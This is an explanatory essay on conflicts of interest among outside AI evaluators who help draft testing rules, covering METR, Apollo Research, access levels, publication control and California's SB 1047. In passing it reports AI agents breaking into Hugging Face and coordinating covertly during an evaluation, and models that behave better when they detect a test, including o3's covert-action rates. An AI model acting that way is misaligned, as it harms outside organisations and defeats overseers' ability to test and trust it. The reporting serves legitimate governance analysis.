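# AI evaluators that help write external-testing rules: conflicts of interest and how other audit industries handled them

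## What outside evaluators do and how a testing rule can benefit them

Third-party evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), test artificial intelligence models built by other organizations. The developers of the most capable models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluators look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into a computer network on its own. Developers have mostly submitted to these tests voluntarily. Since 2023, however, legislators, regulators and developers have drafted laws, codes and pledges that require outside testing or audits, and some evaluators have helped write them.

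An evaluator in that position has a conflict of interest because its own gain could influence a judgement it makes on behalf of others. Having a conflict of interest does not mean that the gain did influence the judgement. What the evaluator might gain depends on what evaluators do and who pays them.

### From access to a published report

Anyone can send questions to a released model, but evaluators who want to test a model before release or see more than its answers must negotiate with the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the two sides almost always settle scope, access and publication rights in a confidential contract written for that evaluation. Most evaluators get "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. A few get "gray-box" access, which also shows them part of the model's working, such as its written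 reasoning. Access to the model's full internals ("white-box"), training data or source code remains very rare. Pre-release testing seldom begins more than a few weeks before launch.

Because the window is so short, evaluators do much of their work before the model arrives. Staff at the British government's AI Security Institute write and approve the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they use the model, a practice they call preregistration, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. *Best Practice* offers guidance for newer evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that they write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure, then check that the questions measure it, that strong models do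 not all score alike on them, and that the answers have not leaked into training data.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the best performance the model is capable of. They rewrite prompts, give the model software tools or train it further on the task. The AI Security Institute wants a "helpful-only" version for this work, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it.

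The Institute runs its tests in tiers. Automated question sets take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual probing and new attack methods. If a model shows a large jump in ability, outside specialists test it for several weeks, sometimes studying whether people perform a task better with the model than without it. The Institute admitted that it did not know how often the automated tests would miss a problem that more intensive testing would find. It also thought the science was too young for any test to certify a model as safe.

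The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, ideally early enough for changes before launch. Their contract determines what the public then learns. One contract seen by Reuters can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. In October 2026, Anthropic was developing three grades of access, which Reuters described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Only evaluators in the lowest grade need approval to publish. Anthropic can still require redactions from the others, but they may dispute those redactions in public.

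### Evaluations and audits

The difference between an "evaluation" and an "audit" affects who can do the work, though people use both terms loosely. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor may run model evaluations, but also reads internal documents, interviews staff and checks whether the company did what it said it would.

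One of METR's reviews is an example of the second kind of work. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined that argument using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding leaves open whether the risk is in fact high. METR relied on Anthropic for the material and still published an unwelcome finding, which is some evidence of independence. But one case cannot show how often evaluators soften their findings, because outsiders don't see when that happens.

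Whether a clause calls for an "evaluation" or an "audit" affects who gets the work. "Evaluation" favours organizations that own test suites for dangerous abilities and know how to elicit those abilities, while "audit" allows accountants, security consultants and product-certification firms to compete for it.

### The suppliers in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist field had only a few hundred full-time employees in January 2026, counting both nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Transluce works on methods for examining the inside of models. Government institutes can be larger. The AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while its American counterpart,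 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less.

Commercial suppliers range from small specialists such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test a model's safeguards by attacking them, to large contractors. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as the company's current evaluators and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

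Taxpayers fund the institutes. Brundage and colleagues describe a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers for the others, and the mix varies by organization. METR, which takes no money from developers, announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). The donors Infobae names include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Money may no longer be METR's tightest constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, complained of trouble hiring enough researchers despite the funds.

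### Why the rule-writers and the testers are the same people

Anyone who drafts a testing requirement needs to know how many weeks a serious test takes, what kind of access makes it more than a formality, and what a report should contain. The people who know this have run such tests, and nearly all of them work for a developer, an evaluator or a government institute. Developers have the clearest interest in weak rules, and governments struggle to match private salaries. A legislator who didn't consult evaluators would therefore probably write a worse requirement.

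The evaluators also have close ties to the developers. Anthropic's list of what an evaluator needs begins with expertise in assessing the most capable models, followed by independence, which includes holding no equity in the company it evaluates. These requirements are hard to meet together because the best place to gain the expertise is inside a developer. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, explained that METR competes directly with developers for staff because it must follow arguments that depend on fine details of how developers train their models. AI companies and safety officials defended this movement of staff, telling Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

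A memo from an Oxford research programme, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shows how the overlap looks on paper. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, ask who should build the tests, which is a slightly different job from running them. They consider four arrangements:

- a government institute builds the test itself;
- the institute builds it jointly with contractors;
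- an outside organization builds it with a grant from an institute, a foundation or a developer;
- the developer builds it.

They then apply nine criteria in two steps, first to identify who can build a given test and then to decide which of those candidates are suitable. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon may need classified information and deep access, so they assign it to the government institutes. A study of whether a model helps people with unclassified biological knowledge needs neither. For that study, the memo recommends that public bodies fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to build their own tests that others can verify.

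Staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the AI Security Institute helped write the memo, as did a vice-chair of the process that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SecureBio builds tests of biological misuse, and the memo recommends public money for third parties that build such tests. The recommendation may well be right. It follows from criteria that the reader can inspect, the authors' biographies appear at the end, and the authors acknowledge that an evaluator who depends on developers for business has a reason to produce favourable results. They add that not every author agrees with every point. But, as in this memo, the people best able to say where the money should go are often among those who could receive it.

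### What an evaluator can gain

The most obvious gain is fees, because someone must perform the tests a law requires and is usually paid to do so. Evaluators may also receive grants, since a foundation that wants a new law to work has a reason to support the organizations able to carry it out. Regulators may need technical help too. For example, METR reports that a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

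For a nonprofit that charges developers nothing, model access may matter more than either. Brundage and colleagues observe that an evaluator needs to stay on good terms with the developer to keep its access, which can quietly pressure it to avoid findings that would jeopardize that access. A legal requirement can entitle evaluators to access they would otherwise get as a favour, but a developer that can choose among several evaluators can still drop one whose findings it dislikes. Access to unreleased models also lets an evaluator learn things its competitors cannot, publish better papers and attract better staff. METR says that it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

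The standing that evaluators can gain from a testing rule is harder to value in money. Curi described a race in September 2026 to become the trusted evaluators of AI systems, at a time when some White House officials thought the existing groups were too closely tied to the leading companies. The winners are invited to advise on the next rule and get to say what a proper test contains. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations lack critical components, such as a measure of how often models create software vulnerabilities. He may be right, but evaluators can also sell more to clients if a proper test needs more components.

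### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a law requires developers to have outside evaluators test 30 models a year, and each test costs $400,000. (All numbers here are invented.) The law creates a market worth $12 million a year. If ten evaluators can do the work and share it equally, each runs three tests a year and takes in $1.2 million.

Now the drafters add a qualification clause that lets only evaluators that have already tested five models before their release perform the required tests. Three of the ten qualify. The testing requirement still creates a $12 million market, but each of the three now runs ten tests and takes in $4 million. The other seven lose a combined $8.4 million, all of which goes to the three.

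| Invented case | Eligible evaluators | Total market | Tests for each | Income for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing requirement alone | 10 | $12 million | 3 | $1.2 million |
| With the qualification clause | 3 | $12 million | 10 | $4 million |

If evaluators charged nothing, they would earn no income from the rule but would still run the same number of tests. Three nonprofits that charge nothing would each get to test ten unreleased models a year instead of three. Knowing whether an evaluator takes fees is therefore not enough to tell whether it has a stake.

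The equal shares and the fixed price are simplifications. With only three sellers, the price would probably rise. Evaluators might also run out of capacity. If each of the three can manage six tests, 12 of the 30 models wait or go untested. This is a realistic worry, since Brundage and colleagues doubt that evaluators could at once provide the most demanding audits to every developer. A requirement brings a fully booked evaluator little extra work, but it does give that evaluator bargaining power over price and access.

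The drafters may have had a good reason for the second clause, since an incompetent test gives false reassurance and experience is an easily checked sign of competence. Thurnherr and colleagues propose accreditation, or official approval, that would endorse good evaluators without shutting others out. That works as long as accreditation is optional. If a law allows only accredited evaluators to perform the required test, accreditation becomes a licence, and whoever wrote the criteria has drawn the line between the three and the seven.

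### Motives, and four questions about the text

Evaluators may ask for mandatory testing simply because they believe untested models are dangerous, and they may have founded their organizations for the same reason. If so, their financial stake followed from their belief, much as a doctor who thinks a vaccine is important may end up running a vaccination clinic. METR's refusal of developers' money fits this explanation and counts against the idea that evaluators are simply after fees, but it isn't evidence about whether they are motivated by access or standing.

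Public support for a testing rule therefore reveals very little about an evaluator's motive, because sincere and self-interested evaluators would both give it. They are more likely to differ on details, such as a qualification clause that matches one organization's record or a strict independence rule that would make its own supporters lose business. Four questions can help in examining those details.

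1. **Who wrote or influenced the clause?** Drafting the words is a stronger form of influence than sitting on an advisory panel, and both are stronger than signing a public letter.
2. **Could they, or an affiliate, supply the service?** An affiliate might be a company in which the drafter holds shares, or a sister organization. An evaluator that could start selling the service within a year belongs here too.
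3. **Does the text favour them beyond what its purpose needs?** The way to check is to look for another wording that would protect the public equally well and admit more suppliers. In the invented example, a practical examination open to all ten evaluators might have done the job of the five-model rule.
4. **What safeguard applied?** The drafter might have disclosed the interest, given up the shares or stayed out of the decision. A committee might have balanced evaluators with people who had nothing to sell, or an official with no stake might have had the last word. A rule might also have barred the drafters from supplying the service for some years, which is the firmest protection and, in a field of a few hundred people, the most expensive one.

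## METR: helping to write safety policies and testing models by invitation

METR started as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. METR says it became a separate organization in December 2023. In its last year under the old name, the team tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also published a template for safety policies that such companies might adopt, so it was helping to write rules for the companies whose models it wanted to test.

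### The 2023 template

ARC Evals set out the template in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In an RSP, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current precautions, and what would make it stop deploying or scaling up its models until those precautions improve. ARC Evals wanted each policy to cover five things:

- limits, meaning the specific signs of dangerous ability that would make further scaling unsafe;
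- protections, the precautions that would contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedures for spotting warning signs early;
- response, including whether the developer is prepared to pause;
- accountability, the means by which staff and outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word.

One of its examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to stop users from getting that help and have security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it couldn't block the harmful help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would secure the weights it had and develop no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

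The template gives outsiders only a small role. Under accountability, ARC Evals asked for "opportunities for third-party critique". It did not ask developers to give outsiders access before release, and a developer could meet the template's terms by running every test itself. ARC Evals saw RSPs as practice for stricter rules that would eventually include industry standards, third-party audits and regulation. In October 2023 it edited the page because some readers worried that the page would seem to present RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

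ARC Evals could have supplied the tests that an RSP calls for, but no clause steered developers towards it, so any benefit was indirect. The template's other worked example was "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, which ARC Evals was researching. A developer that borrowed the example would need a test for it, and ARC Evals was an obvious place to ask. The overlap could be innocent, since people tend to study the dangers they believe in.

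One safeguard was openness: ARC Evals named the people who had shaped the template and credited much of its content to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. The other was that developers were free to ignore the template. METR notes that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea, and this adoption has probably done more for METR's standing than a few paid contracts would have.

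### The wording of Hiroshima and Seoul

Governments soon used the language of external testing too, though loosely. In October 2023 the G7 countries published the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code asking organizations that develop advanced AI to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, which is close to the central idea of an RSP. They also agreed to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". External evaluations could come from "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

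The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments gave evaluators very little. A signatory could decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate, or invite an evaluator in for an afternoon, and still claim to have kept its promise. There is no known evidence that METR or any other evaluator drafted either text. METR's *Careers* page lists among its achievements helping to propose frontier safety policies and contributing to AEF-1, a standard for how evaluators work, but it doesn't list work on either text. The Seoul commitments resemble the RSP template, which suggests that METR's ideas had some influence, but developers that already had such policies could just as easily have brought those ideas to Seoul themselves.

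At least one evaluator's employee wanted more than testing by invitation. Commenting on a 2024 blog post about external testing, a SecureBio employee wrote that the organization would like to test models for biological risks before release. The commenter thought it would be great if the US government mandated that organizations like SecureBio be allowed to do so, because otherwise each developer would decide for itself. Such a rule would benefit the commenter's employer, though the commenter was unusually open about the affiliation and named SecureBio at the start. The comment asked for access and did not mention payment.

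Another commenter, who appears to have worked on METR's side of its collaboration with Anthropic, proposed that whenever at least ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. The commenter meant this as a voluntary pledge. If it became law, "a govt approved auditor" would replace METR in the wording. That change would remove most of the conflict of interest, provided that METR has no say in whom the government approves.

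### Access in 2023 and 2024

In the post, Zach Stein-Perlman complained about how little access evaluators had. He argued that METR did not have continuing relationships with developers or routinely see their models before release, contrary to what many people in AI safety believed. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and, as far as he could tell from public information, had received no special access since. He found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator. Google DeepMind had shared one with the British government's institute, and he considered the access minimal. He later added that Google had paid several outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and had let them turn its safety filters down or off.

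METR has said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected those findings to affect a decision to release. OpenAI didn't let METR fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples) and didn't give it the final version, which had improvements, such as a longer memory for text, that were relevant to the abilities METR was testing.

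People disagreed about why outside testing had stalled. In an online exchange, an Anthropic employee doubted that any third party could yet perform a serious audit. A METR staff member conceded that METR lacked capacity and couldn't promise thorough tests at short notice, but thought that developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. METR could do some useful work with little labour, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing one employee inside a company to observe.

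Anthropic reported that its collaboration with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. The commenter with inside knowledge confirmed that keeping the model running for METR was a nuisance, and blamed an overhaul of Anthropic's systems and a rapid turnover of contacts on both sides. These problems were temporary and don't explain a gap in access that lasted longer than the overhaul. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post recalled an employee of a developer saying that outside evaluators were slow and much worse than the company's own staff at drawing out a model's abilities. If that was a common view, developers may have limited access because they expected to learn little.

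### Longer tests, and who approves the report

By 2025 outside evaluators were regularly testing new models before launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organizations read its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR measured the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half its attempts, with length counted as the time a skilled person would need.

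The tests were often hurried. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests, adapt their tools or repeat a failed run. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

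OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. An evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit the text to OpenAI for written approval. "Confidential information" covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and the evaluator's own work on them. It also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model, so findings from pre-launch tests could stay confidential after the launch, because evaluators usually test an early version that the public never receives. OpenAI said that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to published reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities. Those reports show that evaluators could get approval, but not what their drafts contained.

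METR continued this work in 2026 with a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. In its June post on the model's time horizon, METR said its figures were not robust. A developer can therefore give an evaluator access and still get an inconclusive result, because it is hard to design tests that keep up with the models.

In July, OpenAI's agents, which are models that act on their own with software tools, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August METR took on the different job of investigating how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, also took part in the investigation. METR then began to investigate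 the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These investigations require transcripts and interviews with employees, which METR can't get by sending questions to a released model.

### What counts as access

Rules and pledges often promise evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation can last. They define three levels of access, which they believe correspond to three standards in the Code of Practice.

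| Level | Model access | Information from the developer | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Gray-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

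At the lowest level of disclosure about training data, the developer lists the topics it excluded. At the middle level, it estimates how much material useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes got past its filters. At the highest level, evaluators can run controlled searches of the data themselves. On model access, gray-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own examples, and white-box evaluators can inspect and alter its internal states.

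Experts don't yet agree on where black-box access ends and gray-box access begins. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's written reasoning as black-box access, but Brundage and colleagues count it as gray-box. A developer that promised "gray-box access" and shared only the model's answers and written reasoning could therefore keep its promise under the second definition but not the first.

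Developers have legitimate reasons for restricting access, so a refusal of deeper access is weak evidence that a developer fears what the evaluator would find. An evaluator with gray-box access may be able to work out a model's size or architecture, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. The list was developed in workshops with developers and evaluators, and Google supported the project. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened which file.

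Apollo Research asked for much deeper access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing. The argument rests on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test and to behave better as a result. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, researchers deleted the passages of reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment requires editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

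Evaluators can also miss test awareness if they only read a model's reasoning. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model's output mentioned a possible test in only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's internal activations. If a developer's own testers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. Apollo suggests governments could include these demands in guidelines on the Code of Practice and in standards for buying AI systems.

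Apollo specializes in detecting deception, so rules like these would make its own tests more reliable and perhaps increase demand for them. But much of Apollo's evidence for them comes from a developer's published findings, and the rules would help any evaluator with the skill to use the access. Developers could also refuse a particular kind of access if they showed that it was unnecessary or that an alternative worked equally well. The proposal seems well suited to its stated purpose, though it doesn't settle who would choose the evaluators.

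### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they could observe a model during training, question staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

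Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. That rule would exclude Accenture and leave more room for the specialist nonprofits. But someone with no financial stake might well propose the same rule, because Accenture could lose its other business with Anthropic, as well as the evaluation contract, if it displeases the company.

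A month later Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Between the pledge and this announcement, the companies and the evaluators argued over who would control publication. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", but as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for the report in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, while OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. OpenAI would still redact confidential information, but evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are looser than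 the written approval in its 2025 contracts.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the assessors good choices but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge because they didn't provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several developers signed on 29 September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

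OpenAI had already dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make an embedded evaluator less effective, because much of the value of being inside a company comes from what its staff are willing to say.

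The deepest outside review so far began before the pledges. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its researchers saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

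Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell whether the company made a particular redaction to avoid speeding up AI or to protect its business.

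### Money, free computing and staff

METR refuses money from the leading developers and donations from their employees. Its donors include the AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR has tightened its rule on employees' donations. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, had earlier written that METR was open to them if they came from people other than senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. In the same post she acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove.

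METR's free use of developers' models is harder to classify. METR doesn't count it as funding, but OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and defines that as either direct payment or subsidized use of its models. By that definition, METR accepts a form of payment. Whether METR would struggle without the free use matters more than what it is called. Donations could probably cover access to released models, which METR could buy like any other customer, but nobody sells access to unreleased ones.

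Apollo has disclosed less about these matters. It states in a footnote to its call for deeper access that it has worked with all the leading developers on pre-deployment evaluations, but doesn't mention who paid. OpenAI reports that some assessors decline its money but doesn't name them. CNBC groups Apollo with METR and Transluce as evaluators that "mostly operate as nonprofits", which leaves Apollo's current legal form unclear. Readers can therefore check METR's conduct against its published rules, but Apollo has no equivalent published rules on payment or staff ties. This difference in disclosure doesn't show that Apollo is less independent.

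### The incentive to soften a finding

Suppose an evaluator has found something that a developer would rather keep quiet. Publishing it has some value to the evaluator, because it warns the public and shows that the evaluator is worth listening to. Call that value *V*. Publishing may also annoy the developer. Let *p* be the added chance that the evaluator loses future access as a result, and *A* the value of that access. An evaluator who weighs only these things publishes the finding in full if

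*V* > *p* × *A*.

To use invented numbers, if *V* is 10 and *A* is 100, a 20% chance of losing access means an expected loss of 20, so the evaluator does better by softening the finding. At 5%, the expected loss is 5, so it publishes. The two options are equal at 10%. This pressure can exist without any threat, because the evaluator only has to suspect that candour carries a risk.

The reasoning also applies to evaluators with no interest in money. A nonprofit that wants to prevent a catastrophe may value future access because it hopes to catch a worse problem next year. It could sincerely conclude that a mild report today serves the public better than a harsh one that ends its access. This case is perhaps more worrying, because the evaluator's good intentions make access so valuable to it.

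A legal right to access lowers *p*, but how much depends on who holds the right. If the law gives it to a particular evaluator, or a regulator assigns evaluators to developers, an offended developer can't easily drop its critic. If the law only obliges the developer to admit *some* qualified evaluator, the developer can still drop its critic, and the law may even make things worse because it creates more tests to perform, often for a fee, so each evaluator has more to lose.

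| Invented situation | Chance of losing access (*p*) | Value of access (*A*) | Expected loss (*p* × *A*) | Better choice when *V* is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by invitation | 20% | 100 | 20 | Soften |
| A regulator assigns the evaluator | 2% | 100 | 2 | Publish |
| The law requires a test, the developer picks among many evaluators | 20% | 150 | 30 | Soften |
| The law requires a test, but few evaluators qualify | 5% | 150 | 7.5 | Publish |

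The last row shows a trade-off. A strict qualification rule is suspect when the evaluators who qualify helped write it, but it also makes each of them harder to replace, and so freer to criticize developers. Opening the market to many suppliers lowers prices but makes it easier for a developer to find a lenient one.

Exclusivity would have a similar effect on *A*. One measure under discussion in October 2026 to prevent leaks would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The evaluator would then depend on a single developer for all its deep access, and would lose that access if the relationship broke down.

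The formula leaves out some of the ways a developer can respond, such as keeping an unwelcome evaluator but giving it a week instead of a month, an older version of the model or slow answers to its questions. A right to "access" does little to prevent this unless the law also specifies how much time and what depth of access the evaluator gets, which is a good reason for the detail that Charnock and colleagues and Apollo propose. A developer with a right to redact also has less need to intimidate anyone, because it can remove the damaging passage itself.

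### What has happened to evaluators who criticized

METR's recent record suggests that it is at low risk of losing access. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and said it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than three months after METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo has reported deceptive abilities in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and OpenAI still chose it as an assessor in November. No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn access because of a critical report.

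But these findings hurt the developers less than they might seem to. Evidence that appeared after the model's release led METR to agree with Anthropic that the risk in question was very low. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the speed of Anthropic's research matched his own, and Amodei was already calling for a slower pace. METR didn't tell a developer in any of these cases to hold back a model that it was about to sell.

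A public remark by METR's Ajeya Cotra comes closer to a real test, though its effect on METR's access is not yet known. After reading the November assessment alongside Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, she thought the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She made the remark while Anthropic was preparing for its initial public offering, and it appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

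METR and Apollo are also unusually hard to drop. They're the best-known organizations in a very small field, and in the autumn of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to convince the public that they welcomed scrutiny. A new evaluator unknown to journalists would have much less protection. Its first contract with Anthropic might also give the company the right to approve its reports, which METR's contract does not.

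The nearest thing to a public example of a developer refusing METR access is the long gap after Claude 2. Nothing suggests that the gap was a punishment, since METR's agreements had left it no right to publish anything that might offend. But it does show that access can lapse for a year or more without either side explaining why. According to METR (2026), the names of the developers behind unreleased models and the timing of its tests are among its most closely guarded secrets, and only the researchers directly involved may know them. This secrecy protects developers' plans and helps METR earn their trust, but it also means that if a developer quietly stopped inviting METR today, outsiders would probably see only that no report had appeared.

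## California's SB 1047 and the Gray Swan dispute

A 2024 dispute in California was about money, whereas METR's possible gains from the rules it influenced were mostly access and standing. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047, a state bill that would have made developers hire outside auditors. He also had a financial stake in Gray Swan, which he had co-founded to sell AI safety products. After journalists pointed out the stake, he gave it up.

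### The bill and its sponsors

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model then in existence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis for legislators.

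The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It required a developer to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training a model, and publish a redacted copy;
- be able to shut the model down;
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them;
- take reasonable care over safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained;
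- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

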